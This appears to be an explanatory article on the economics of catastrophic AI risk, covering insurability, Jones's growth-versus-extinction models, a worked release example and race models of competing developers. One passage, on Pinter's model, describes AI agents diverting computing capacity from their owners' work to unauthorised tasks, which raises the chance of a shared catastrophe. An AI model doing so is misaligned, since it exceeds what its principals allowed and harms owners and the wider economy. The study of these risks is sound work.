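# Uninsurable catastrophic AI risk: market outcomes, the social optimum and liability insurance

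## Markets, planners and risks that cannot be insured

An uninsurable catastrophic AI risk is a chance that an AI system does harm on a scale, or of a kind, that no insurer, company or financial contract could compensate for. The companies that create such risks compete to build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It is not obvious whether they take more or less risk than would be best for everyone together, because firms can be too cautious as well as too bold, and a risk is not too large merely because nobody insures against it. Stating the question precisely requires a few ideas from welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges how well an outcome serves the people it affects.

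### The market outcome and the planner's optimum

*Unit 8 Supply and demand*, a chapter of CORE Econ's free online textbook, illustrates a market with students trading second-hand books. At $8 a copy, students want to sell 24 copies and other students want to buy 24. A seller who asks $9 finds no buyer, because someone else asks $8, and a buyer who offers $7 gets no book. Nobody gains by trying a different price, so the price stays at $8. This is a competitive equilibrium, the outcome when each firm and household does the best it can for itself at given prices.

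Taking prices as given requires many traders, each too small to move the price. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, who watch each other closely. Where they race, a better concept is a race equilibrium, in which each developer makes the best choice for itself given what the others are doing.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. If one student would sell a textbook for as little as $5 and another would pay up to $12 for it, a sale at $8 would make both better off, so the outcome without the sale is inefficient. Under strict conditions, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, a result known as the first welfare theorem.

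Efficiency is a weak test, though. A world in which one person owns everything can be efficient, because any gift would leave the owner worse off. The planner's optimum is a stricter standard. It is the level of risk and safety that a hypothetical planner would choose after counting the gains and losses of everyone affected. A parent who limits the volume of music at home does something similar, weighing the teenager's fun against the baby's sleep, while the teenager would consider only the fun.

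The planner's optimum depends on the weight given to a dollar for one person relative to a dollar for another, and someone has to choose these weights. Moving from the market outcome to that optimum can also hurt some people. If a planner delays a profitable AI release, the shareholders lose money. Unless the people who gain safety compensate them, the delay is not a Pareto improvement, even if the gains are many times the losses.

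### Insurance and hedging

If a driver has a $20,000 car and there is a 1% chance each year that thieves take it, the expected claim is 1% of $20,000, or $200 a year. An insurer will sell full cover if the premium is at least that much. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* sets out the same example in symbols. In practice the premium is higher than the expected claim, and the difference, called the loading, pays for staff, capital and profit. With 10,000 such policies, the insurer expects about 100 thefts and $2 million in claims a year. The actual number of thefts will stay fairly close to 100 because thefts are largely independent of one another.

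Insurance is one form of hedge, which is any holding that gains value when something else a person owns or earns loses value. A wheat farmer can also hedge before the harvest by selling futures, contracts that fix a price now for grain to be delivered later. If the price of wheat falls, the gain on the contracts offsets the lower revenue from the crop.

Both arrangements move a loss from one person to another without making theft less common or wheat prices more stable. Insurance can even make theft more likely, because a driver with full cover has less reason to lock the car, so insurers usually leave part of each loss with the policyholder.

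### The two problems that "uninsurable" mixes together

People who call AI risk uninsurable may mean that a developer puts risk on others without paying for it (an externality), or that a household cannot offset the risk to its own income or wealth (a missing hedge).

CORE Econ illustrates the externality with banana plantations. From 1972 to 1993, plantation owners in Guadeloupe and Martinique used the pesticide chlordecone against weevils. It washed down the rivers into prawn farms, crab swamps and lobster grounds, destroyed the livelihoods of fishing communities and made people who ate the fish ill. The owners had weighed the price of the pesticide against the extra bananas, but they did not have to pay for the harm to others.

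*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a subtler form of the externality for AI. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models firms whose AI agents may divert computing capacity from the owner's work to an unauthorised task. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Investors know about this danger and allow for it when they value AI capacity, but each takes its probability as given and ignores how their own investment slightly raises it for everyone else. An externality can therefore exist even when investors understand the risk and developers would suffer in the disaster themselves. The owners of an AI company would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason for caution, but that reason reflects only their own small share of the lives at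 stake. Pinter gives a more modest real-world example of one firm's agents harming another, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Many everyday risks are hard to insure. CORE Econ gives the examples of unemployment, which private firms rarely insure, and a bad grade in an important exam, which is almost impossible for a student to insure against. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar problem with AI. (Chen is an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board; AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.) In the baseline case, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less than before (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Shares in listed AI companies would offset some of that loss, but much of the gain goes to founders' stakes and other private holdings that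 the household cannot buy, and some goes to companies that do not exist yet.

Either problem can occur without the other. If the fishermen of Martinique had held perfect insurance on their incomes, the plantations would have sprayed just as much, and the insurers would have borne the loss. If the French state had taxed the pesticide at its full social cost and kept the money, the plantations would have sprayed less, but any fisherman still harmed would have gone uncompensated. When drought ruins an uninsured farmer, a hedge is missing but there is no polluter. The two problems are easy to confuse because one payment can sometimes solve both. If the plantations had owed the fishermen full damages and had been able to pay, the owners would have faced the cost of the harm and the fishermen would have been compensated. For AI catastrophes, it is doubtful that those responsible could pay full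 damages.

### Why a risk may be uninsurable

Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, calls a risk uninsurable if, given the economic environment, no transfer of it would benefit both the buyer and the seller. Insurability therefore depends on who is trading and on what terms, as well as on the risk itself. Lloyd's of London once covered the capture of the Loch Ness monster, even though there are no useful statistics on it, but nobody will insure a person against divorce.

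Insurers tend to work from a checklist. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense a classic one, published by Berliner in 1982, into six conditions:

- the loss happens by chance;
- the insurer can estimate its probability and size;
- different policyholders' losses are largely independent;
- the largest possible loss has a limit;
- buyer and insurer can agree on a premium;
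- the policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because of the cover.

Catastrophic AI risk can fail to meet nearly all of these conditions for insurability. Better data or more capital would fix some of these failures but not others, so it matters which conditions the risk fails to meet.

No institution can insure against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes insurers and AI researchers, accept this in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, their plan for an AI insurance market. But they think that insuring the lesser risks that tend to accompany extinction risk might help to control extinction risk itself.

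Losses that strike everyone at once are harder to insure. If the 10,000 cars all had the same lock, and thieves learned to open it in one year out of a hundred, each car would still face a 1% risk. But the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years and $200 million in the other, while collecting premiums of about $2 million a year. The average loss would be the same, but the insurer would have to hold much more capital. AI carries a similar risk. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other firms build their products) behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the only truly new obstacle to insurability among the AI threats they mapped.

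Uncertainty about probabilities raises the price of insurance before it makes a risk uninsurable. Gollier reports an experiment in which Cabantous asked 78 French underwriters to price two risks with the same loss. One had a known probability of 0.2%, while the other was equally likely to have a probability of 0.1% or 0.3%, which also averages 0.2%. The underwriters added an average loading of 35% to expected claims for the known risk and 78% for the ambiguous one. For a $1 million loss, where expected claims are $2,000, the premiums would be $2,700 and $3,560. At a 35% loading, the higher premium would correspond to a probability of about 0.26%, closer to 0.3% than to the average of 0.2%.

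This need not prevent a market. Buyers who dislike ambiguity just as much will also pay more for cover, and Gollier concludes that trade breaks down only if insurers dislike it more than their customers do. Insurers may well dislike it more, because an underwriter who underestimates a risk causes a visible loss, whereas nobody notices the business lost by overestimating it. Still, the odds in the experiment were within a factor of three of each other, and informed people can disagree by far more than that about the odds of an AI catastrophe.

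Some risk-sharing contracts cannot be made because one party does not exist yet. People not yet born would bear much of the harm from a lasting catastrophe, but they cannot buy protection today or charge anyone for exposing them to the risk. Gordon and Varian, in *Intergenerational Risk Sharing*, see no reason to presume that markets or families allocate risk efficiently to future generations, and they look to government debt and transfers instead. The same obstacle partly explains Chen's missing hedge, because the founders of future AI companies are not yet around to sell shares in them.

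The most common obstacle to insurance is that the insurer cannot see how much care the policyholder takes. Gollier blames this for the lack of cover against many environmental and technological risks, where the policyholder has a great deal of control over the danger. Inspection can help with this problem, to the extent that an outsider can judge an AI developer's precautions.

### Three classes of loss and an example release

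The obstacles arise at different sizes of loss, which suggests sorting losses by who could pay for them. An insurable accident is a large loss that insurers or the developer could pay in full. A survivable catastrophe exceeds both the developer's assets and the capacity of private insurance, but courts, states and victims still exist afterwards. Trout and colleagues put private insurance capacity in the low tens of billions of dollars. After extinction, nobody would be left to claim compensation or pay it.

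The same kind of event can fall into different classes, depending on the size of the loss and the developer's wealth. A cyberattack by AI agents would be an insurable accident if it cost $5 billion, but a survivable catastrophe if it cost $1 trillion. A $50 billion loss is an accident if the developer can pay it and a catastrophe otherwise.

The arithmetic uses a hypothetical case, called the example release, in which a company releases a new frontier model. The numbers are invented for easy multiplication and are not estimates for any real system.

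| Class of loss | Chance each year | Size of the loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurable accident | 0.5% (1 in 200) | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Survivable catastrophe | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | $2 trillion | $1 billion |
| Extinction | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | everyone dies | depends on the value put on lives |

The losses fall on people outside the company, and courts can take up to $100 billion of the company's assets to compensate them. That is five times the loss from the accident but only one twentieth of the loss from the catastrophe. The catastrophe is a tenth as likely as the accident but accounts for ten times as much expected loss.

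The analysis first compares how much of this risk a planner would accept with how much competing developers take. It then covers whether complete risk markets, with a tradable claim for every possible state of the world, would close the gap between the two, and what effect missing hedges have on their own. Finally, it compares liability, insurance premiums and state action, in that order, against the same gap.

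## Finding how much risk society should accept

The table for the example release has no dollar figure for extinction, and a planner needs one to weigh the release's dangers against its benefits. The usual starting point is the value of a statistical life, which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Because this figure is based on choices about small risks, it is not the price anyone would accept for certain death.

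US agencies use the value of a statistical life to judge safety rules. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The calculations here use a round $10 million, as does the best-known economic analysis of extinction risk from AI.

### A rule for when to stop

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, presents that analysis in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024. He imagines an AI that society can run for as long as it chooses. Each year the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g and there is a chance δ of human extinction. After T years, survivors consume c = c0·exp(gT), where c0 is consumption today, and the chance that anyone has survived is exp(−δT). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that consumption stays constant forever afterward.

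Utility, u(c), measures how good a year of life is at consumption c, with death set at zero. For N people and a discount rate ρ on future years, a constant yearly utility that lasts forever is worth N·u(c)/ρ today. The planner therefore chooses T to maximise

exp(−δT) · N · u(c) / ρ, with c = c0·exp(gT).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, −δT + ln u(c) plus a constant. One more year of AI lowers the first term by δ. It also raises consumption by the fraction g, which raises ln u(c) by g·c·u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra dollar. The planner stops when the loss equals the gain, which gives the rule

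v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

N and ρ drop out because they scale costs and benefits equally. The remaining term, v, is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6 in the United States today.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The expected loss from running it for another year is 1% of 6 times consumption, or 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner keeps it running. At a 2% risk, the expected loss rises to 12% and the planner never switches the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

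### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

At a 1% risk, the planner stops once v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures the curvature of utility. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar to them falls to a half if γ = 1 (log utility) and to a quarter if γ = 2.

If today's consumption is 1, log utility gives v = 6 + ln c. Then v reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which requires consumption to rise 55-fold and takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − exp(−0.4), or one in three. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

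| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI at 1% yearly risk | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction | Years of AI at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The first two rows differ so much because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better, which justifies little risk of losing all of it. Log utility has no upper limit, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

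In Jones's second model, society accepts or rejects the AI once and for all, and consumption grows at 2% a year without it. With γ = 2, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for an AI that brings 10% growth. The limit rises only to 7.1% for a singularity, meaning infinite consumption at once. With log utility (γ = 1), the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a singularity. Jones finds that result unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature assumes γ above 1.

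The evidence on γ is less settled than this suggests. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites studies finding that the value of a statistical life is 5% to 10% higher when income is 10% higher. In Jones's framework, that implies a γ of 0.3 to 0.8. A γ of 2 would require the value of a life to be about 22% higher for the same difference in income. With γ at 0.8 or below, v falls as people grow richer and never reaches 10, so at a 1% yearly risk the planner would never switch the AI off. This evidence is hard to dismiss as irrelevant to the distant future, because the planner with γ = 2 stops at a level of consumption that many Americans already have.

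The upper limit could also be too low if it is estimated from today's goods, because new medicines and other inventions may improve the best life that money can buy.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find a much lower tolerance for risk. Assuming γ = 2, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth with AI, their planner accepts a one-off extinction risk only if it is below 1 in 100,000. With log utility and the other assumptions unchanged, the limit is 45%. The 1 in 100,000 limit depends heavily on how they scale utility. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. What people pay for safety implies a far lower value than 47,000, so Jones's limits are the better guide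 if γ is 2.

People also differ in how much risk they would accept. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a v of 2.5 and would want the AI turned on even at a 2% yearly risk. Richer people would accept less risk because they have more to lose and gain less from the AI. A single planner's optimum averages over these differences.

### Longer lives and later generations

An AI that could speed up growth so much might also cure diseases. Jones considers one that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable extinction risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. With γ = 3, it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%.

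Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do. Suppose people discount their own future at 1% a year. With a 1% death rate, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of today's utility. With a 0.5% death rate, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 25% risk of extinction would reduce that expected value from 67 to 50, so a person would break even by accepting this risk in exchange for the lower death rate, even without any gain in consumption.

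Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the risk that a planner should accept. If AI only raises consumption, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. In one of Jones's cases, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Part of that increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which means that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. Jones therefore adds a case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%.

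These results treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger. Jones accepts that many people would disagree, and that their view would imply lower limits. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument that people should be warier of a risk that strikes everyone together than of an equal risk that strikes them separately.

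### Spending to reduce the risk

A planner can also pay to make the AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how large that payment should be. He compares the risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and which Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

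Safety spending would remove only part of the risk, so the model adds a measure of its effectiveness. People should spend until the last dollar is worth as much to them as the reduction in risk it buys. If s is the share of income spent, the condition is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend slightly under 2% of its income.

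Jones's baseline uses more optimistic assumptions about how much spending can reduce the risk. Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

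Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the risk, how much spending could reduce it, and the other inputs. The best level of spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the chance of extinction.

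Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised the paper for taking on the question but doubted the Covid comparison. Covid deaths and the costs of avoiding them were visible, while the AI danger is more speculative and it is less clear what safety spending would achieve. Climate change may be a closer parallel, and the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% on preventing it. Lashkari also questioned how far to trust surveys of AI experts, because the framing of a question can change the answer. Many safety proposals would also slow AI development, so society cannot choose its safety budget separately from how much AI it builds.

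### The option to pause

In Jones's first model, the yearly risk never changes and growth stops when the planner switches the AI off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) relaxes both assumptions. If the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, a planner with near-log utility runs the AI for 15 years rather than 37, and a planner with γ = 2 never switches it on.

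Houlden then considers a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It helps only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the planner discounts the future very little or the risk falls to 0.9%. Otherwise, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety. Houlden also calculated the ideal length of a pause, but reported in 2025 that, because of a coding error, the calculation had missed some cases where pausing was worthwhile.

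If AI would save lives, delaying it would also lead to deaths. If it would halve a 1% annual death rate, it would save 0.5% of the population each year. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay would therefore have to cut the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point for the expected lives saved to equal those lost.

How much a pause reduces the risk depends on what researchers achieve during it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. Computing power quadruples each year in the model, so after a year's delay the lab can repeat its old research programme with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for other work, including safety. Under one such policy, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers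 lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Those numbers are based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and on an assumed minimum for how productive safety research is. If safety research is less productive than that, the lab needs longer to reach the same safety target, perhaps longer than it can wait without losing its lead to a rival.

### Fat tails

So far, the planner has known the odds. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that ignorance about the odds can dominate the whole calculation. He considers people who must infer from limited data how widely their future consumption might vary. Even if the shocks follow a bell curve, they don't know exactly how wide it is. Averaging over the possible widths gives a distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme losses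 are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve.

Extra consumption is also most valuable in the worst outcomes. With γ = 2, a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. Far enough into the tail, this value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little consumption after a disaster.

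Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and put a floor under consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on how much society would pay to avoid its own destruction. If γ is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when survival is worth 100 years of consumption, and 0.1% when it is worth 1,000 years. Any such floor removes the infinity, but the recommended policy then depends heavily on where the floor lies, and nobody knows how to set it. The problem disappears only if there is solid knowledge of a limit on the total damage.

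Weitzman (2011) defended his basic ideas rather than their technical details in a symposium that also included articles by economists William Nordhaus and Robert Pindyck. Pindyck objected that an extra dollar cannot become infinitely valuable, however poor people are. If its value has a ceiling, a fat-tailed risk justifies only finite spending, and a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more. A ceiling avoids the infinite result, but it is difficult to decide how high the ceiling should be.

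Jones's models avoid the infinity because extinction reduces utility to zero and no further. But the tail still matters for the example release, where the $2 trillion catastrophe costs $1 billion a year on average. A $20 trillion loss would add another $1 billion a year if it were a tenth as likely, or $5 billion if it were half as likely. There is little past experience of AI disasters to show which probability is closer to the truth.

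### The value of the example release

There are about 340 million Americans. At $10 million each, their lives are worth $3,400 trillion, and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of losing them all costs $34 billion a year. The accident adds $0.1 billion and the survivable catastrophe $1 billion:

$0.1 billion + $1 billion + $34 billion = $35.1 billion a year.

Society should accept the release only if its yearly benefit is more than $34 billion, or about $103 for each American. The benefit includes the company's profit, what users gain beyond the price they pay, and any lives saved. The extinction risk amounts to 3,400 expected American deaths a year, so medical advances that prevented as many deaths each year would offset the $34 billion.

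The planner's optimum requires passing this test and also taking every precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents. Halving the extinction risk would be worth $17 billion a year. That value does not justify Jones's large spending shares here, because the extinction risk adds up to only about 0.01% over ten years, a hundredth of Jones's baseline. If spending were no more effective than in that baseline, the best safety budget in Jones's model would be zero. Precautions for the release are therefore worth buying only if they are cheap or unusually effective.

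The total includes only Americans, although extinction would kill everyone. At $10 million for each of the world's roughly 8 billion people, the extinction term would be $800 billion a year. Agencies often use lower values for lives in poorer countries, which would reduce the figure, and a worldwide calculation would also have to include benefits to people abroad. The total also leaves out future people. Jones's modest allowance for one further generation triples the value at stake, which would raise the American extinction term to $102 billion a year.

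The calculation also ignores risk aversion about money, since it treats a rare $2 trillion loss as equal to a certain loss of $1 billion a year. If all Americans shared the loss equally in one year, each would lose about $5,900, roughly a tenth of a year's consumption. With γ = 2, the planner would value the risk at $1.1 billion a year instead of $1 billion. If the loss fell on a fifth of the population, each of them would lose about half a year's consumption, and the figure would be $2.1 billion.

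Neither correction changes the total much, because extinction accounts for 97% of it. The probability of extinction matters far more. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the release would have to bring more than $341 billion a year in benefits.

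## Finding how much risk competing developers take

A planner should accept the example release if it is worth more than about $103 a year to each American. Suppose that all Americans owned equal shares of the company, used its product equally and faced the same dangers, and that one of them, chosen by lot, decided on the release. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 100,000 chance of death would cost that person $100 a year, and their share of the other two losses would add about $3. They would approve the release if it brought them more than about $103 a year, as the planner would.

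Nobody in this example can insure against extinction or the $2 trillion catastrophe. The private choice is still best for society, because the decision-maker faces the same mix of gains and dangers as everyone else. The lack of insurance therefore does not by itself prove a market failure. The private choice differs from the social optimum when the decision-maker gains more or loses less than other people do, or when several developers decide separately.

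### A developer who gains more than others

Jones's planner never switches on an AI that brings 10% growth at a 2% yearly risk of extinction, because v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, is already above the limit of 10%/2% = 5. Suppose instead that one developer controls the AI and that the developer's own consumption grows by 30% a year while it runs. The limit rises to 30%/2% = 15. With risk aversion of 2, v = 7c − 1, where c is the developer's consumption relative to its starting level, so v reaches 15 when c is 16/7, or about 2.3. The developer would therefore run the AI for ln(16/7)/0.3 = 2.76 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − exp(−0.02 × 2.76), or 5.4%.

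For the developer, this gamble is as good as a permanent 27% rise in consumption. For someone whose consumption grows at 10% a year while the AI runs, it is as bad as a permanent 9% cut, because that person faces the same chance of death for a smaller reward.

This developer starts with average consumption, but the owners of AI companies are rich. With risk aversion of 2, anyone who consumes more than 2.3 times the US average, or about $91,000 a year, has a v above 15 and would leave the AI off. Such people can be too cautious. Someone who consumes ten times the average has a v of 69 and would refuse 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, although the planner would accept 10% growth at that risk for 4.5 years.

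The effect of wealth is weaker with log utility, where a person who consumes 1,000 times the average has a v of about 13 and would still switch the AI on at a 2% risk. If risk aversion is below 1, as the studies that Lashkari cites suggest, wealth can make owners accept more risk. Unequal gains could therefore make the market take more risk or less. Rivalry is a stronger reason to expect too much risk, because it can lead developers to release an AI that they would all prefer nobody released. In a 2026 thesis, Currie adds a race to Jones's model and finds that racers also stop once they are rich enough, but often not at the best point for society.

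### The race to deploy first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an influential early model of such a race in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper on sharing the profits from AI, sets out a version in which firms differ in how fast they can develop AI, and safety work slows them down. A firm that cuts safety work improves its chance of winning, which encourages its rivals to do the same.

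In the 2016 model, the race was more dangerous when the teams knew each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later showed that this knowledge can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concentrates on the moment of deployment. Two rivals can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V to whoever deploys first. Otherwise, there is a disaster that costs each of them D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

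first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

rival: −(1 − π)D.

The expected disaster loss, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a developer who believes the rival is about to deploy compares them. The developer therefore deploys as soon as V is above I/π, however large the disaster would be. But V must be above [I + (1 − π)D]/π for deployment to leave the first developer better off than if nobody had deployed, and above [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π for it to leave the two developers better off in total.

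If I = 10, π = 0.9 and D = 100, the race starts when the AI is worth 11.1. The leader breaks even at 22.2, and the two developers combined break even at 33.3. The table shows the expected payoffs at three values of the AI. If neither developer deploys, both get zero.

| Value of a safe AI | First to deploy | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −6.5 | −10 | −16.5 |
| 25 | 2.5 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 35 | 11.5 | −10 | 1.5 |

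At a value of 15, the first developer expects to lose 6.5 but would lose 10 by letting the rival go first. Tan calls the range between 11.1 and 22.2 the "suicide region". If D rises from 100 to 1,000, the race still starts at 11.1, but the threshold for society rises to 233. For the same reason, Tan doubts that the warning from a limited disaster would slow the race unless it led to new rules.

At a value of 25, the developer would deploy even without a race, because it gains 2.5 and ignores the rival's loss of 10. Ending the race would prevent deployment at a value of 15 but not at 25. The threshold of 33.3 is also too low for society, because Tan's planner counts only the two players and a real disaster would hurt many other people.

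A developer that thinks its own AI is safer has a further reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. By going first, it expects to reduce the chance of losing 100 by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment. The developer would then deploy even if the AI were worth almost nothing, and a larger potential disaster would make it more eager to do so. Both developers may believe that their own AI is safer, although at most one can be right.

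Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to charge a developer who deploys an unsafe AI. The charge would have to be twice the cost of a global disaster (2D, or 200) to raise the trigger from 11.1 to 33.3. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much, but points out that a smaller charge would still raise the trigger.

Developers would deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm followed. This would avoid the need to collect money after an extinction. But it differs from the charge in Tan's equations, which applies only to AI that turns out to be unsafe. Under the deposit scheme, a developer whose unsafe AI passed the certifier's tests would pay nothing.

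The other remedy is to share the prize. If the rival receives a share S of the AI's value, the trigger becomes I/[(1 − 2S)π]. A one-third share raises the trigger to 33.3, and an equal split removes any reason to go first. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share the extreme profits of a successful AI. A clause that gave a third of the value to the public instead of the rival would raise the trigger only to 16.7, because the loser would still get nothing.

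### Whether rivals can hold back together

Tan assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. If they could rely on each other to wait, each would prefer the payoff of zero from waiting to the loss of 6.5 in the first row of the table. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines when such restraint is stable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks.

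In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost c. Accelerating alone therefore pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains a country 0.3 × 80 = 24 before the cost, c. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both accelerate and end up with 50 each, when they would have had 60 at the baseline pace.

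If c is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets 44 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back, so joint restraint is stable. But if the other country has already accelerated, the disaster cost is unavoidable and a country that holds back gets −4 instead of 20, so joint acceleration is also stable. The size of the danger cancels out as it does in Tan's model, but only once the rival is racing. Tan replies that the AGI race has already begun, so a developer should expect its rival to accelerate.

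Restraint can be easier when countries choose their pace repeatedly. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round and c is 10. A country then sticks to the baseline pace if, in rounds without AGI, doing so earns it at least 1.6 more than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace must earn it at least 14 more. A country can also deter its rival from cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently, as long as it can detect the cheating.

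In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object more broadly to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The second argument applies only if the opponent would otherwise have slowed down, and Tan disagrees with Abraham and colleagues about whether it would have.

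In two models of competing firms, the risk that firms take depends heavily on what their rivals can see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that each advance their technology until they choose to stop for good. Suppose the next step would raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival stood still, but carry a 3% chance of ending both firms' profits forever. The firm would rather stop, as long as its rival also stops. If the rival sees the stop immediately, it faces the same choice and stops too, so the firm can safely stop first. If firms learn of each other's decisions too slowly, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm has too little trust that its rival is rational, every equilibrium has this outcome.

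In their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause while safety research catches up and then resume. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is intermediate, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer one. The level of risk matters in this model, unlike in Tan's, because each firm can respond to the other before disaster strikes. Restraint is harder when firms see each other's internal progress only after a delay, since a firm can build a larger lead in secret.

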